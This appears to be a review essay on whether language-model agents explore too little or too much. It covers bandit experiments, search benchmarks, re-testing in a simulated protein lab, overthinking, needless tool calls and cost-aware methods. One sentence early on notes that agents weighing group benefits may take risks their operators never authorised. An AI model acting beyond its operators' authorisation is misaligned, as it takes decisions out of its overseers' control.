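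Ten self-interested agents using the same strategy stop experimenting when their belief that the option is good falls to 12%, the same point as an agent working alone. If both groups start with a belief of 30%, Keller and colleagues' formulas imply that the self-interested group will miss a good option 32% of the time, compared with 3.5% for the cooperating group. As the cooperating group approaches its stopping point, each agent's benefit from one more experiment falls to a tenth of what the agent running it gives up, so a self-interested agent would have quit much earlier.

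The self-interested group also learns more slowly, because its members start spending part of their time on the safe option before the probability falls to 12%. Taking turns can speed up learning, especially if the members share the work evenly. A limited number of turns doesn't increase the total amount of experimentation, because whoever goes last has no reason to continue below 12%. If the turns keep getting shorter and there is no last turn, the total can come close to the cooperative amount, although the group still gets there too slowly.

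Bolton and Harris also found an opposite effect, in which an agent may experiment more now because its results could persuade others to experiment sooner, and it will learn from them. Keller and colleagues' model has no such effect, because after the first payout there is nothing left to learn. *Strategic Exploration for Innovation* (Li, 2021) found that, in a model of innovation, shared knowledge can speed up later discoveries enough to offset much of the temptation to wait.

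A company that runs all ten agents can avoid the problem by assigning the trial to one of them and counting the benefit to all ten jobs. This is harder when the agents work for different companies, since the company that runs the trial gets only a tenth of the benefit. Counting benefits to a whole group can also make an agent more willing to take risks, including ones its operators never authorised.

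## Do language-model agents explore too little?

Small and older language models often explore too little, even when the only downside is using up part of a fixed budget. The strongest agents of 2026 explore far more and learn a lot from it, but their results can vary widely between runs.

### The first bandit tests

Krishnamurthy, Harris and colleagues (2024), in *Can Large Language Models Explore In-Context?*, gave GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Llama 2 a bandit problem with five buttons. One button gave a reward 60% of the time and the other four 40%. In each round, the model read the results so far and chose a button. Most games lasted 100 rounds. The researchers used 32 prompt designs. Some hinted that the model should balance exploration against exploitation (acting on what it already knows). Others replaced the raw list of results with an average for each button.

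Nearly every combination of model and prompt failed, usually because the model stopped choosing the best button early on and never returned to it. With the simplest prompt, GPT-4 did this in more than 60% of 500-round games. In 5 of 10 games that lasted 100 rounds, it never chose the best button in the second half. A rule that always picks the button with the highest average so far failed about as often (48% of games), while an upper confidence bound method failed in 2%. With a few prompts, GPT-4 instead explored too much and kept choosing all five buttons about equally often.

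The harm from exploring too little did not show in short games. Over 100 rounds, GPT-4 with the simplest prompt had a higher median reward than the upper confidence bound method, because it did very well in the games where it happened to settle on the best button. Over 500 rounds, it fell far behind that method.

The only combination that worked reliably was GPT-4 with the hint, the averages and an instruction to reason step by step. Replacing the averages with the raw results raised the share of games in which GPT-4 abandoned the best button from 3% to 12%.

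### Exploring and exploiting tested separately

A model can miss the best option by trying too few options or by misreading the results. In *Should You Use Your Large Language Model to Explore or Exploit?*, Harris and Slivkins (2026) separately tested how well models explore options and how well they interpret results.

In a test of exploitation, models saw a finished set of results for five buttons and had to say which had done best. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 made more mistakes when the list was longer or the top two buttons were closer together. GPT-5-mini was always right. Some of the failures in the 2024 experiments may therefore have come from misreading the results, a problem that newer models have largely overcome in simple cases.

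They still struggled when the best choice depended on the situation. In one test, the value of each action depended on a written description of a room and its contents. GPT-5.2 did worse than linear regression, a basic statistical method that chose correctly about 70% of the time even though it fits straight lines and the true relationship wasn't one.

Harris and Slivkins tested exploration by asking models to shortlist options from a set too large to try one by one. For each of 943 people, a model chose 10 films out of 1,682, and a standard bandit method then ran for 1,000 rounds to learn which of the 10 that person liked best. Shortlists from Mistral-7B, a small open model, averaged 735 points out of 1,000, compared with 570 for random shortlists.

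In another test, GPT-4o read the summary of a research paper and suggested five possible titles. Across six areas of physics, the suggestions' average similarity to the real title ranged from 0.68 to 0.83, where 1 is a perfect match. A search method that picked titles from related papers scored between 0.39 and 0.52, but it was a weak baseline because it could only reuse existing titles. Both tests show that models can suggest good paths, but not whether a model would spend enough of its own budget trying them, because a separate algorithm decided how to spend the budget.

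*Disentangling Exploration of Large Language Models by Optimal Exploitation* (2025) uses a different method to separate exploration from exploitation. It calculates how much an ideal decision-maker could have earned from what the agent discovered. If that amount is below the maximum possible, the agent explored badly. Any further shortfall in the agent's actual earnings comes from poor use of its discoveries. By this measure, models with better language and reasoning skills tended to explore better.

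### Settling for the first good option

JafariRaviz, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Failing to Explore*, gave models a fixed number of queries to find the best solution to a hidden problem. They built three tasks, each with a trap that looks good early on:

- In HillSearch, the model picks a number between 0 and 10 and learns the height of a hidden curve at that point. The curve has one narrow peak with a height of 20 and seven others no higher than 5.
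- In TreeSearch, the model explores a branching network of 772 points. Some branches start with high rewards that soon level off, and others start low but climb steadily.
- In MaxSatSearch, the model sets 15 switches and learns how many of 120 hidden conditions it has met. Eighty of the conditions are copies of one that requires four particular switches to be right, so the model can't score more than a third of the maximum until it gets all four.

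The researchers compared the models with simple programs. In HillSearch, for example, the program spends 80% of its queries on points spread across the whole range, and the rest near the best point it has found. Scores are the best result found, as a fraction of the maximum, with a budget of 48 queries:

| | HillSearch | TreeSearch | MaxSatSearch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple program | 0.97 | 0.96 | 0.84 |
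| GPT-5 | 0.72 | 0.63 | 0.78 |
| GPT-5-mini | 0.77 | 0.64 | 0.67 |
| GPT-5-mini, more reasoning | 0.58 | 0.54 | 0.66 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 0.41 | 0.63 | 0.62 |
| Qwen3-4B | 0.27 | 0.91 | 0.39 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.33 | 0.71 | 0.45 |

The models often settled near a local maximum, a point better than its neighbours but not the best overall. In one failed HillSearch run, Qwen2.5-7B spread its first 6 queries across the range and then used the other 42 around low peaks. Distant queries would have used no more of the budget than nearby ones, and a poor result carried no penalty because only the best one counted.

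When the researchers replaced one run of 48 queries with four separate runs of 12 and kept the best result, GPT-5's score on TreeSearch rose from 0.63 to 0.94. One long run could have made the same queries, so this is further evidence that GPT-5 used its 48 queries badly.

These results have two limitations. The researchers designed the traps and wrote the simple programs themselves, so the programs suited the tasks. They also ran GPT-5 with minimal reasoning. More reasoning lowered GPT-5-mini's score on all three tasks but raised the smaller GPT-5-nano's score on HillSearch from 0.31 to 0.48, so it's hard to predict how GPT-5 would have done with more reasoning.

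### Inferring errors from behaviour

An agent's final score doesn't show whether it explored badly, and a single choice rarely does. In the tests by Krishnamurthy and colleagues, even the upper confidence bound method picked the least-tried button between 9% and 46% of the time, depending on how the earlier results had been produced. Park, Kim and colleagues (2026) dealt with this in *Exploration and Exploitation Errors Are Measurable for Language Model Agents* by counting as errors only those moves that no reasonable strategy would include.

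Their agents move around a grid one cell at a time and can see only which directions are open. Some cells contain subtasks, which the agent has to complete in the right order to reach a goal. It may take three steps for every open cell on the map. A subtask is "ready" if the agent knows where it is and has met its requirements. At each step, the method uses what the agent has seen to work out what it should be doing:

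| Situation | What the agent should do |
|---|---|
| Nothing is ready | Explore |
| The goal is ready | Go to the goal |
| A subtask is ready, and no unvisited cells remain | Go to a ready subtask |
| A subtask is ready, and unvisited cells remain | Either explore or go to a ready subtask |

A move is an error if it doesn't take the agent into, or closer to, any cell worth visiting. This rule alone would miss an agent pacing back and forth between two such cells, because each step brings it closer to one of them. The method therefore also tracks repetition since the agent last made progress. When several cells are worth visiting, a move is also an error if it closes a loop, or if it takes the agent through the same passage or cell for at least the third time. The agent can walk down a dead end and back once without penalty, but going down it again counts as an error.

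An error counts against exploration if the agent should have been exploring, and against exploitation if it should have been using what it knew. If either would have been acceptable, the error counts against both.

Across 13 models, exploration errors (on a logarithmic scale) accounted for about 95% of the variation in success rates, and exploitation errors for less than 1%. Some of this is inevitable because an agent can't complete subtasks it never finds. The measure also counts wasted moves, so a high score can mean that an agent explores inefficiently rather than stops too soon. Willingness to explore also seems to matter. Of four prompts that the researchers tried with GPT-4.1, one that told it to prioritise unvisited cells produced the highest success rate.

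### Why models explore too little

Researchers have proposed several causes of too little exploration. Greedy training rewards and poor use of history have the best evidence, because experiments have changed each one while keeping the model the same and measured the effect.

*Look Before You Leap* tested agents in three text-based worlds (a household, a science laboratory and a crafting game). The agents had no task to complete and were told to learn as much as they could in up to 100 steps. The paper measured coverage, the share of important places, objects and possible actions that each agent discovered. Reinforcement learning that rewarded only task completion reduced Qwen3-4B's coverage from 28.5% to 18.8% and Qwen2.5-7B's from 22.2% to 12.6%. After this training, Qwen2.5-7B stopped after about 9 steps on average instead of 50.

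The training was still worthwhile, because it raised Qwen3-4B's average success on tasks from 23% to 74%. A model that already knows how to do a job also needs to explore less. Exploring less became a problem when the researchers moved objects and changed some rules in the household world, where success fell substantially. In failed attempts at ordinary tasks, a model with this training repeated earlier actions 63% of the time and sought information only 1% of the time.

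In *When Greedy Wins*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained two small Qwen2.5 models on bandit problems. Some copies learned from worked examples of the upper confidence bound method, and others by reinforcement learning over games of 50 rounds. The trained models matched standard bandit methods on average, even in games six times as long, but they were more likely than the untrained models to give up on the best option early. Average performance can look good despite this because many good games make up for a few disastrous ones.

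Greedier play isn't always a mistake in short games, since the threshold for exploring rises when there are fewer rounds left. But some models became greedier even when they were rewarded for copying the upper confidence bound method's choice in each round. That method picks the option with the best average so far most of the time (in 76% of rounds in tests by Krishnamurthy and colleagues), so a model may be able to earn most of the reward without learning when to try something else.

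Hua and colleagues argue that the usual rewards undervalue actions that are informative but not immediately correct. They add that estimating the value of such actions from the model's current behaviour can make the problem worse, because a model that can't yet use information well gains little from collecting it.

Training can't be the only cause, because summarizing an agent's history can also greatly improve its results. Park and colleagues gave agents a running summary of the cells they had visited, the unvisited ones they could reach, and the subtasks that were ready. The agents could have worked all of this out from earlier messages. With the summary, GPT-4.1's success rate rose from 63% to 93%, and the share of its steps that counted as exploration errors fell from about 30% to 5%. JafariRaviz and colleagues found that periodic summaries raised Qwen2.5-7B's score on HillSearch from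 0.33 to as much as 0.62. Their summaries also identified unexplored gaps and included a question about whether the search was stuck, so some of the gain may have come from those hints.

Poor use of history isn't the full explanation either. GPT-5-mini read the bandit results perfectly in Harris and Slivkins's simple test, but it scored only 0.64 on TreeSearch, where it had at most 48 results to track.

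Poor uncertainty estimates are another plausible cause of under-exploration, but the evidence is less direct. Kaddour and colleagues found that some agents are badly overconfident, and an agent that is too sure of its first plan is less likely to check it. Suppose the coding agent gives the rewrite a 95% chance of working when the true chance is 30%. It will start the rewrite without a trial and average 44 points, instead of the 68 it would have averaged by building the trial first. None of the experiments above varied only a model's confidence, so they can't show how much under-exploration comes from overconfidence.

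An agent can also spend many steps on too narrow a set of ideas. *OPINE-World* (2026) describes an agent playing one of the ARC-AGI-3 puzzle games that kept joining the same pieces in different ways, although the solution needed another kind of interaction. At step 928, its notes were still about the same construction. With more steps, it would probably have tried more variations of the same failed idea.

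### Do these results apply to the strongest agents?

Small models are a poor guide to how much frontier agents explore. In the same test where Qwen3-4B covered 28.5% of its surroundings, GPT-4.1 covered 49.3% and Claude Opus 4.5 covered 89.5%. The researchers gave each model's notes to Qwen3-4B before it attempted tasks in the same worlds. Claude's notes raised Qwen3-4B's success rate by 8.6 percentage points on average, while Qwen3-4B's own notes lowered it by 2.2. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro completed every map in the grid test, so it is too easy to reveal weaknesses in the best models.

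*ExplorationBench* (2026) is a harder test, with ten frontier systems and two artificial worlds. One is a small programming language with a manual that is wrong in 31 ways. For example, the language secretly alters every whole number, so a command to print 100 prints 127. The agent has four rounds in which to run experiments. It then loses access to the tools and has to solve 70 new problems. Each system made three attempts, and the four with the highest best scores did as follows in the programming world:

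| System | Best attempt | Average | Worst attempt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 89.0% | 73.5% | 49.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 88.1% | 79.5% | 73.8% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 79.0% | 39.7% | 6.2% |
| Kimi K3 | 79.0% | 38.7% | 5.7% |

No system scored above 15.7% before it started experimenting, so exploration accounts for most of these scores. The main weakness is reliability. Kimi K3's best and worst attempts were 73.3 points apart under the same budget, while scores varied far less when a system answered the same questions again without exploring further. More exploration sometimes lowered the score, and 6 of the 30 attempts in this world ended at least 3 points below an earlier score.

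In the best attempts, Claude Opus 5 correctly stated 27 of the 31 hidden rules and GPT-5.6 Sol stated 28. Giving them the complete list raised their scores by only about 4 points, to 92.9% and 91.9%. Most of their errors therefore came from misapplying the rules, which more exploration might not have fixed.

*ExplorationBench* also suggests that agents benefit from choosing their own experiments. When the researchers made each system repeat the experiments from its best attempt instead of choosing its own, 9 out of 10 scored lower. This comparison exaggerates the benefit because it sets the best of three attempts against a single attempt. But randomised experiments barely helped, so the choice of experiments does matter.

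Results from one toy task don't transfer well to another. The correlation between systems' rankings in the programming world and in the other world, which tests logical proofs, was only 0.35, where 1 would mean identical order. Names can also affect results. When Park and colleagues replaced meaningless codes with the names of ingredients and dishes, GPT-4.1's success rate on a set of small maps rose from 15% to 45%, but Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite stayed at 25% and made more exploration errors. An abstract test can therefore underestimate how well some models explore in a familiar setting.

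The newest results suggest that strong agents differ from weak ones more in how well they explore than in how much. In *Unsatz* (2026), nine agents tried to make scientific discoveries in 80 artificial worlds without being told what form the answer would take. GPT-6 Astra solved 48 and Claude Fable 5.1 solved 38, while no other agent solved more than 24. GPT-6 Astra used 93% of its budget on average, while DeepSeek and Kimi models used 90% of theirs but solved about a third as many worlds.

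Some frontier agents still search narrowly in more ordinary work. *You Know What I Mean* (2026) tests whether agents can find the item that someone mentions in a conversation. Agents often chose correctly when they came across the right item, but many failures happened because they never did. Claude Code with Opus 4.7 found the right item in 72% of cases and made very few unnecessary tool calls. Gemini 3 Flash searched more widely and was slightly more accurate overall. Claude Code should have searched more if a wrong answer does serious harm and a search takes little time or money, but it may have stopped at the right time if searches are slow or expensive.

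Whether agents explore too little depends on costs that these benchmarks mostly leave out. *ExplorationBench*, for example, records how much each system explores but doesn't subtract it from the score, so an agent loses no points for running an experiment that isn't worth its cost. *Explore or Confirm?* (Karim and Keon, 2026) made five models divide a fixed budget between trying new candidates and retesting promising ones, and found both too much exploration and too little.

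## Do language-model agents also explore too much?

Language-model agents also explore too much, most often by repeating checks. They can do this while leaving better options untried.

### Re-testing in a simulated laboratory

Karim and Keon measured both errors in a simulated search for useful proteins. Their employer, Xstendyl, released the simulation as a benchmark and training environment.

The simulation has 160,000 candidates, each a string of four letters from an alphabet of 20. Each has a hidden true value of up to 8.76. An agent has 15 rounds of four measurements, and it can use each measurement to test a new candidate or retest an earlier one. A reading equals the true value plus random noise, typically about 7% of that value. About 15% of measurements return nothing. Only 7% of candidates work at all, and the simulation rejects requests to measure the rest. An agent that requests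 four of these rejected candidates in a row loses the measurement. After the last round, the agent picks one candidate, and its score is that candidate's true value.

The experiment used three landscapes, or tables of true values. A computer generated one, and the other two came from published measurements of the proteins GB1 and PhoQ. Karim and Keon scrambled the letters in the protein data so that models couldn't answer from memory. With the real letters, Opus 4.7 named the best GB1 variant in the first round of 11 of 20 runs.

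They compared five models with a basic script, which tries one-letter changes to its best candidate and re-tests that candidate a fixed number of times per round. The table gives the share of measurements that went to re-tests and the average true value of the final pick:

| | Re-tests, generated | Pick | Re-tests, GB1 | Pick | Re-tests, PhoQ | Pick |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.7 | 75% | 7.62 | 63% | 4.78 | 63% | 1.89 |
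| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 94% | 7.70 | 92% | 1.12 | 64% | 2.13 |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 91% | 7.76 | 96% | 0.84 | 90% | 0.83 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 44% | 7.67 | 19% | 6.36 | 24% | 2.37 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 14% | 7.69 | 11% | 4.90 | 15% | 1.72 |
| Basic script | 24% | 7.87 | 1% | 6.09 | 1% | 2.05 |

Three models spent most of their budget on re-tests. On the generated landscape, by contrast, Gemini 3.1 Pro's final pick in 78% of runs was a candidate it had measured only once. All five models did worse than the script there, but the margin is small, and the script had an advantage because the researchers chose its number of re-tests after seeing which number worked best. Without re-tests, the script scored 7.71, about the same as the models. The gaps on GB1 are much more convincing.

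A re-test is useful when it might change the final pick. Suppose two candidates have true values of 8.0 and 8.3. An agent that measures each once will prefer the worse one 36% of the time, and measuring each four times lowers this to 24%. A wrong choice loses 0.3, so the six extra measurements reduce the average loss by only about 0.04. The three models that re-tested most would have gained more from testing new candidates. On the generated landscape, the best candidate they measured was 0.94 to 1.04 below the maximum, compared with 0.67 for the script, though they chose almost perfectly among the few they had measured. Gemini 3.1 Pro found candidates about as good as the script's, but lost 0.38 by picking the wrong one, compared with 0.23 for the script.

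The right amount of re-testing depends on how close the best candidates are in value. On the generated landscape, the noise easily reorders the top ten, and the script does best with one re-test per round. It does best with no re-tests on the proteins, where the top candidates are further apart. On GB1, re-testing would start to help only if the noise were about eight times as large.

Some of the models' re-tests could not have told them anything new. In a separate one-round test, Karim and Keon told the models that readings were exact, but Opus 4.7 still spent 24% of the round on re-tests, Gemini 2.5 Flash 45% and DeepSeek V3.1 56%.

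The researchers tried three remedies on these models. A running summary of the readings and a description of how the landscape was built each changed the share of re-tests by at most five percentage points. A list of ten untried candidates, each one letter away from one of the agent's three best, lowered that share by 18 to 31 points. On GB1, Gemini 2.5 Flash and DeepSeek V3.1 had used their 60 measurements on an average of only 3.9 and 2.4 different candidates. With the list, their final picks improved by more than 3 points.

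Karim and Keon conclude that these models re-test because they run short of new candidates worth trying. The simulation rejected about 72% of the new names the models proposed. The risk of losing a measurement can't be the main reason, since the models still spent about 75% or more of their budget on re-tests when rejections carried no penalty. But a simple statistical model did part of the search by ranking the list's entries using the agent's readings, so the improvement doesn't show that the agents could have found such candidates without help.

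The shortage of re-tests was harder to fix. The researchers replayed Gemini 3.1 Pro's runs and replaced the last round with re-tests of its top three candidates. This recovered only 23% of what the model had lost by picking the wrong candidate, because four measurements are too few to check dozens of candidates that have each been measured only once.

In a real laboratory, testing a new variant costs more than a re-test because somebody has to make the variant first, so the best share of re-tests may be higher. All five models also ran with reasoning switched off or at its lowest setting.

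### The value of computation

An agent can also explore by thinking longer before it chooses, without taking any external action. *Computing the Value of Computation for Planning* (2018) treats the result of such thinking as internal information, unlike the external information a test provides.

Stuart Russell and Eric Wefald set out the theory in 1991. The value of a computation is the expected improvement in the agent's choice, minus the cost of computing. De Sabbata, Sumers and colleagues (2024), in *Rational Metareasoning for Large Language Models*, give a formula that amounts to

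value of *c* = E[maxₐ *U*(*a* | *b*′)] − maxₐ *U*(*a* | *b*) − cost of *c*,

where *U*(*a* | *b*) is the expected utility of option *a* under the agent's current beliefs *b*, and *b*′ is what it will believe after computation *c*. The agent should keep thinking as long as some computation has a positive value, and then act. This is Good's comparison between looking first and choosing now, with a cost subtracted. If the coding agent could find out whether the rewrite works by spending 4 points on reasoning about code it has already read, the thresholds would again be 10% and 90%.

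Hay, Russell and colleagues (2012), in *Selecting Computations*, proved that the best policy performs, on average, no more computations than the value of perfect information divided by the cost of one computation. When the rewrite has a 30% chance of working, perfect information is worth 12 points. If each step of reasoning costs half a point, the agent should take no more than 24 steps on average. At a 5% chance, perfect information is worth 2 points and the limit is 4 steps.

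Because the limit applies to the average, one very long chain of reasoning doesn't prove that an agent thinks too much. In an example from Hay and colleagues, an agent chooses between a familiar option that succeeds half the time and a new one whose success rate is equally likely to be one third or two thirds. With a suitable penalty per simulation, the best policy is to keep simulating the new option until its successes and failures differ by two. This usually happens quickly, but about 2% of the time the agent is still undecided after ten simulations.

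An agent that looks only one step ahead tends to stop thinking too early, just as it tends to stop outside tests too early. Bandit methods aren't designed for choosing what to simulate either. They limit how often an agent tries bad options because each real trial of one loses reward. Simulating a bad option takes no more computation than simulating a good one, so these methods lead the agent to simulate unpromising options too rarely. They also have no rule for when to stop.

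*Fine-Grained Decision-Theoretic Search Control* (Russell, 2013) describes a program for the board game Othello that estimates the value of each computation and stops when no computation has positive value. It won six of eight games against a standard program that searched six moves ahead, and it examined about 76,000 positions compared with its opponent's 4.6 million.

### Overthinking and switching too early

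Language models don't normally calculate the value of thinking, so researchers look for extra reasoning that doesn't improve the answer. *Do NOT Think That Much for 2+3=?* (2024) found that early reasoning models used 1,953% more tokens than ordinary models to add 2 and 3. On maths benchmarks, the extra reasoning rarely improved accuracy and varied little in strategy.

*Do LLMs Overthink Basic Math Reasoning?* (2025) compared 53 models on basic maths. Reasoning models were less accurate than the others, although they used about 6,780 tokens on average compared with 378. A strict token limit is a poor remedy, because accuracy fell from 72% to 44% with a limit of 1,024 tokens.

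That study compared different models, so something other than reasoning length may explain part of the gap in accuracy. De Sabbata and colleagues instead trained the same model in two ways. One method rewarded only correct answers. The other rewarded reasoning that made the correct answer more likely and penalized every token. Llama-3.1-8B averaged 215 tokens with the first method and 146 with the second, and was about equally accurate (62% and 64%). So about a third of the reasoning it produced with the first method was unnecessary.

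Overthinking can also cancel out the savings from using a small model. In *OckBench* (2025), Qwen3.5-9B averaged 116,200 tokens and solved 21.5% of the problems, while a much larger model from the same family averaged 26,200 tokens and solved 67.5%. But small models sometimes need to think more. *Do LLMs Really Need 10+ Thoughts* (2025) found that on simple reasoning tasks, switching on reasoning helped mainly models with fewer than 4 to 8 billion parameters.

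On hard problems, a model may waste computation by abandoning good ideas. In *Thoughts Are All Over the Place*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2025) divided the reasoning of QwQ-32B-Preview and DeepSeek-R1 on difficult maths and science questions into separate lines of thought. On average, wrong answers were 225% longer than right ones and contained 418% more switches between lines of thought. One wrong answer contained 25 lines of thought. The first, which took 411 tokens, could have led to the solution, but the model abandoned it and used another 7,270 tokens.

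Hard problems could cause both the switching and the errors, so Wang and colleagues checked whether the abandoned ideas could have worked. They gave two other models the correct answer and asked whether each line of thought could have reached it. The models judged that over 70% of the wrong answers contained at least one that could. This figure is probably too high, because the models wrongly accepted 18% of the bad lines of thought in a trial of the method. If such mistakes were independent, the models would wrongly accept at least one line of thought in 87% of answers that contained ten bad ones.

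An intervention gives better evidence that premature switching causes some errors. When the researchers made words that signal a switch, such as "alternatively", less likely to appear, QwQ-32B-Preview became more accurate without retraining. Premature switching does the most harm late in a path with several steps, because the path becomes more valuable with each success, as the rewrite did in the example with three checks.

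### Needless tool calls

*SMART* (2025) defines tool overuse as using a tool when the model could have completed the task from its own knowledge. In *LLM Agents Already Know When to Call Tools* (2026), Llama-3.3-70B made 1,482 calls on 750 easy tasks. *The Tool-Overuse Illusion* (2026) found that models averaged 0.93 calls on simple problems and only 0.05 to 0.15 more on complex ones, so they hardly adjusted their tool use to their needs. *Calibrate-Then-Act* also reports needless retrieval. In *CARE-PO* (2026), a judge model reviewed an agent's calls one at a time and found that the agent could have skipped 61% of them or merged them with a neighbouring call. Some returned nothing new, and others exactly repeated an earlier call.

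Such figures can make an agent look more wasteful than it is, because they rely on hindsight. Suppose an agent is 80% sure of an answer, a mistake would lose 10 points, and a search deducts 1 point and always finds the truth. The search prevents an average loss of 2 points, so the agent should run it. Yet 80% of the time the search will only confirm the agent's answer, and a judge could mark it as redundant.

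*Judged Useless, Queried Anyway* (Zhang, Wan and colleagues, 2026) avoids most of this problem by comparing agents' actions with the agents' own judgments at the time. Each agent could take up to eight actions to answer a question that required two facts from a small collection of texts. In some runs, the researchers broke the search tool so that it returned only paragraphs about other subjects. After each result, they asked a copy of the agent whether the result was useful.

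The agents recognised 97–100% of the broken tool's results as useless, but most kept searching. After five useless results in a row, five of the seven agents stopped searching and answered on no more than 7% of questions. Claude Haiku 4.5 reached this point on 284 questions and answered one of them. When the researchers forced it to answer, it got 114 right.

The original instructions didn't mention the limit of eight actions or the penalty for leaving a question unanswered, so continuing may have been reasonable. When the researchers added both to the instructions, the smaller models did answer, but mostly with their last action. When allowed twice as many actions, they made about twice as many calls to the broken tool and were no more successful. Stating a price for each call didn't make the smaller models stop any sooner.

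A rule in the surrounding software worked for every model. After an agent judged five results in a row useless, the software removed every option except answering. Claude Haiku 4.5's average success rate across working, broken and recovering tools rose from 50% to 60%. These agents already had the information they needed to stop, so better estimates alone would not have fixed the problem.

General instructions to use tools less are not a good substitute. In *LLM Agents Already Know When to Call Tools*, these instructions also reduced calls on hard tasks, where the models needed them.

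### Many checks, few possibilities

An agent can check the same few possibilities too many times and still examine too few others, so these results are consistent with the evidence that agents try too few new options. Gemini 2.5 Flash, for example, used 60 measurements on about four of 160,000 candidates, which was too many for those four and left too little exploration of the rest.

The coding agent could make the same mistake. Suppose it gives the rewrite a 30% chance of working and gets a negative result from the noisy trial, which lowers the chance to about 9%. A second trial wouldn't help, because even a positive result would raise the chance to only 43%, and the agent would still prefer the lock. Testing the queue instead would gain 10 points on average. An agent that repeats the trial and then installs the lock therefore loses 4 points by exploring the rewrite too much and misses the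 10-point average gain by not exploring the queue.

Premature switching is the reverse problem, in which the model considers many possibilities but learns too little about each. Telling an agent to explore more could make either problem worse, depending on how it uses the extra steps.

Greater variety doesn't guarantee a better result either. When Karim and Keon switched on reasoning for Opus 4.7 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, the models tried 4 to 7 more candidates per run on the generated landscape. Their final picks were worse than without reasoning, mainly because the best candidates they found were also worse.

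## Can agents be taught to weigh cost against uncertainty?

A language model can weigh cost against uncertainty well in a simple problem if it has the probabilities. Training on rewards alone can teach it a fixed habit, such as always testing first. In more realistic tasks, the hard part is getting probabilities good enough to improve its choices.

### Calibrate-Then-Act

Calibrate-Then-Act, a method from Ding and colleagues, estimates the relevant probabilities separately, adds them to the agent's instructions, and lets the agent decide what to do. They tested it on three tasks with Qwen3-8B, a small open model. In each task, a wrong answer earns nothing, and every exploratory step multiplies the reward for a right answer by a discount between 0 and 1. With a discount of 0.6, a right answer earns 0.6 after one step and 0.36 after two.

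One task is a variant of Weitzman's problem in which one of three boxes contains a prize worth 1. The agent can either check a box or commit to one without checking it.

| Set-up | Games that matched the best policy | Average reward |
|---|---|---|
| No probabilities, reasoning off | 11% | 0.441 |
| No probabilities, reasoning on | 23% | 0.476 |
| Probabilities, reasoning off | 20% | 0.436 |
| Probabilities, reasoning on | 94% | 0.625 |
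| Best policy | 100% | 0.649 |

Some of the jump from 23% to 94% was inevitable, because no agent can play perfectly without knowing which box is most likely to hold the prize. But the probabilities helped only when Qwen could reason before it acted. In one game, the boxes had chances of 4%, 68% and 28%, and each check multiplied the prize's value by 0.2. With reasoning on, Qwen calculated that checking the most likely box first would yield 0.192 on average and committing to it would yield 0.68, so it committed. With reasoning off, it checked the 4% box, then the 68% box, and then chose the last one, by which time the prize was worth 0.04.

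The paper's main text gives a one-line version of the best policy: commit if the likeliest box's probability is above the discount, and otherwise check that box. This can be wrong when there are more than two boxes. Suppose the probabilities are 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 and the discount is 0.6. Committing immediately yields 0.50 on average. If the agent checks the likeliest box first, it finds the prize half the time, and otherwise it can commit to the next box, which now has a 60% chance. That plan yields

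0.6 × (0.5 + 0.5 × 0.6) = 0.48.

The agent should therefore commit, but under the one-line rule it would check, because 0.5 is less than 0.6. The rule values a check at the full 0.6, which assumes that one check always locates the prize. That is true with two boxes, since an empty box means the prize is in the other, but with three the agent may still have to guess. An agent following the rule never commits too soon, but with these probabilities it checks when it should commit at any discount between 0.5 and about 0.62, and loses up to 0.1.

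The algorithm and proof in the paper's appendix avoid this mistake because they compare, at every stage, the value of committing with the value of checking. Ding and colleagues scored the agents against that algorithm, so the mistake doesn't affect the 94%.

### Calibrated answers, little extra reward

In the question-answering task, nobody knows the true probabilities. The agent can answer a factual question from memory, or search a collection of texts once and then answer. It should search if the discount times its chance of being right after a search is higher than its chance of being right from memory. For example, if it has a 58% chance after a search and a 20% chance from memory, it should search when the discount is above about 0.34.

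Ding and colleagues estimated Qwen's chance of answering correctly from memory by asking how confident it was, then adjusting its stated confidence using its record on other questions. This reduced the calibration error, the average gap between confidence and accuracy, from 0.618 to 0.029. The reward rose only from 0.283 to 0.293, a difference small enough to be due to chance on 1,000 questions.

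| Strategy | Questions searched | Correct | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never search | 0% | 22.6% | 0.226 |
| Always search | 100% | 57.8% | 0.213 |
| Qwen decides, reasoning off | 97.7% | 61.9% | 0.244 |
| Qwen decides, reasoning on | 61.4% | 50.1% | 0.283 |
| Qwen decides with probabilities, reasoning on | 65.3% | 51.2% | 0.293 |

A low calibration error doesn't show that an agent can tell which questions it can answer. An agent that gave itself a 22.6% chance on every question would be perfectly calibrated, because that is how often it is right. It could still adjust to the discount, searching only when it was above 0.39, and would earn about 0.26. To do much better, it would have to know which questions need a search.

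### A habit of testing first

In the file-reading task, the agent can test for each of three facts about a file's format, or it can guess all three and run its code. A tiny separate model turned clues in the file's name into probabilities. The model's best guess for each fact was right 67% of the time, which is about the highest accuracy possible because the researchers had picked the formats partly at random.

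Whether an agent should guess before testing depends on how much running code reduces its reward. If it makes three guesses, each with a 67% chance of being right, all three are right about 30% of the time. Suppose each test multiplies the reward by 0.8, and an agent whose guess fails then runs all three tests and tries again. If two code runs reduce the reward as much as one test, so that each run multiplies it by 0.89, guessing first yields 0.56 on average and testing first yields 0.46. If one run reduces it as much as four tests, multiplying it by 0.41, guessing first yields 0.18 and testing first yields 0.21.

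Ordinary reinforcement learning didn't teach Qwen to make this distinction. After training on the discounted reward, it always ran a test before any code, regardless of their relative cost. When Ding and colleagues trained it with the probabilities in its instructions, it adapted to the relative cost, and its average reward was 0.268 instead of 0.259. The gain was statistically reliable only when running code cost no more than a test. When code cost two or four times as much, always testing first did about equally well.

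Much of the benefit came from the probabilities. An agent that had the same probabilities but always guessed first was statistically indistinguishable from the adaptive agent at three of the four penalty settings, and clearly worse only when running code carried the same penalty as four tests. Training the model without probabilities raised its reward from 0.229 to 0.259, whereas giving the untrained model probabilities raised it only to 0.240.

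These tasks also penalize exploration in an unusual way. Because the discount applies only to right answers, an agent that is likely to fail has little to lose by exploring. A step with a discount of 0.9 lowers the agent's expected reward by 0.09 if it expects to earn 0.9, but by only 0.01 if it expects to earn 0.1. A real user pays the same for the computation and waits just as long in either case.

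### Calculating the value of a question

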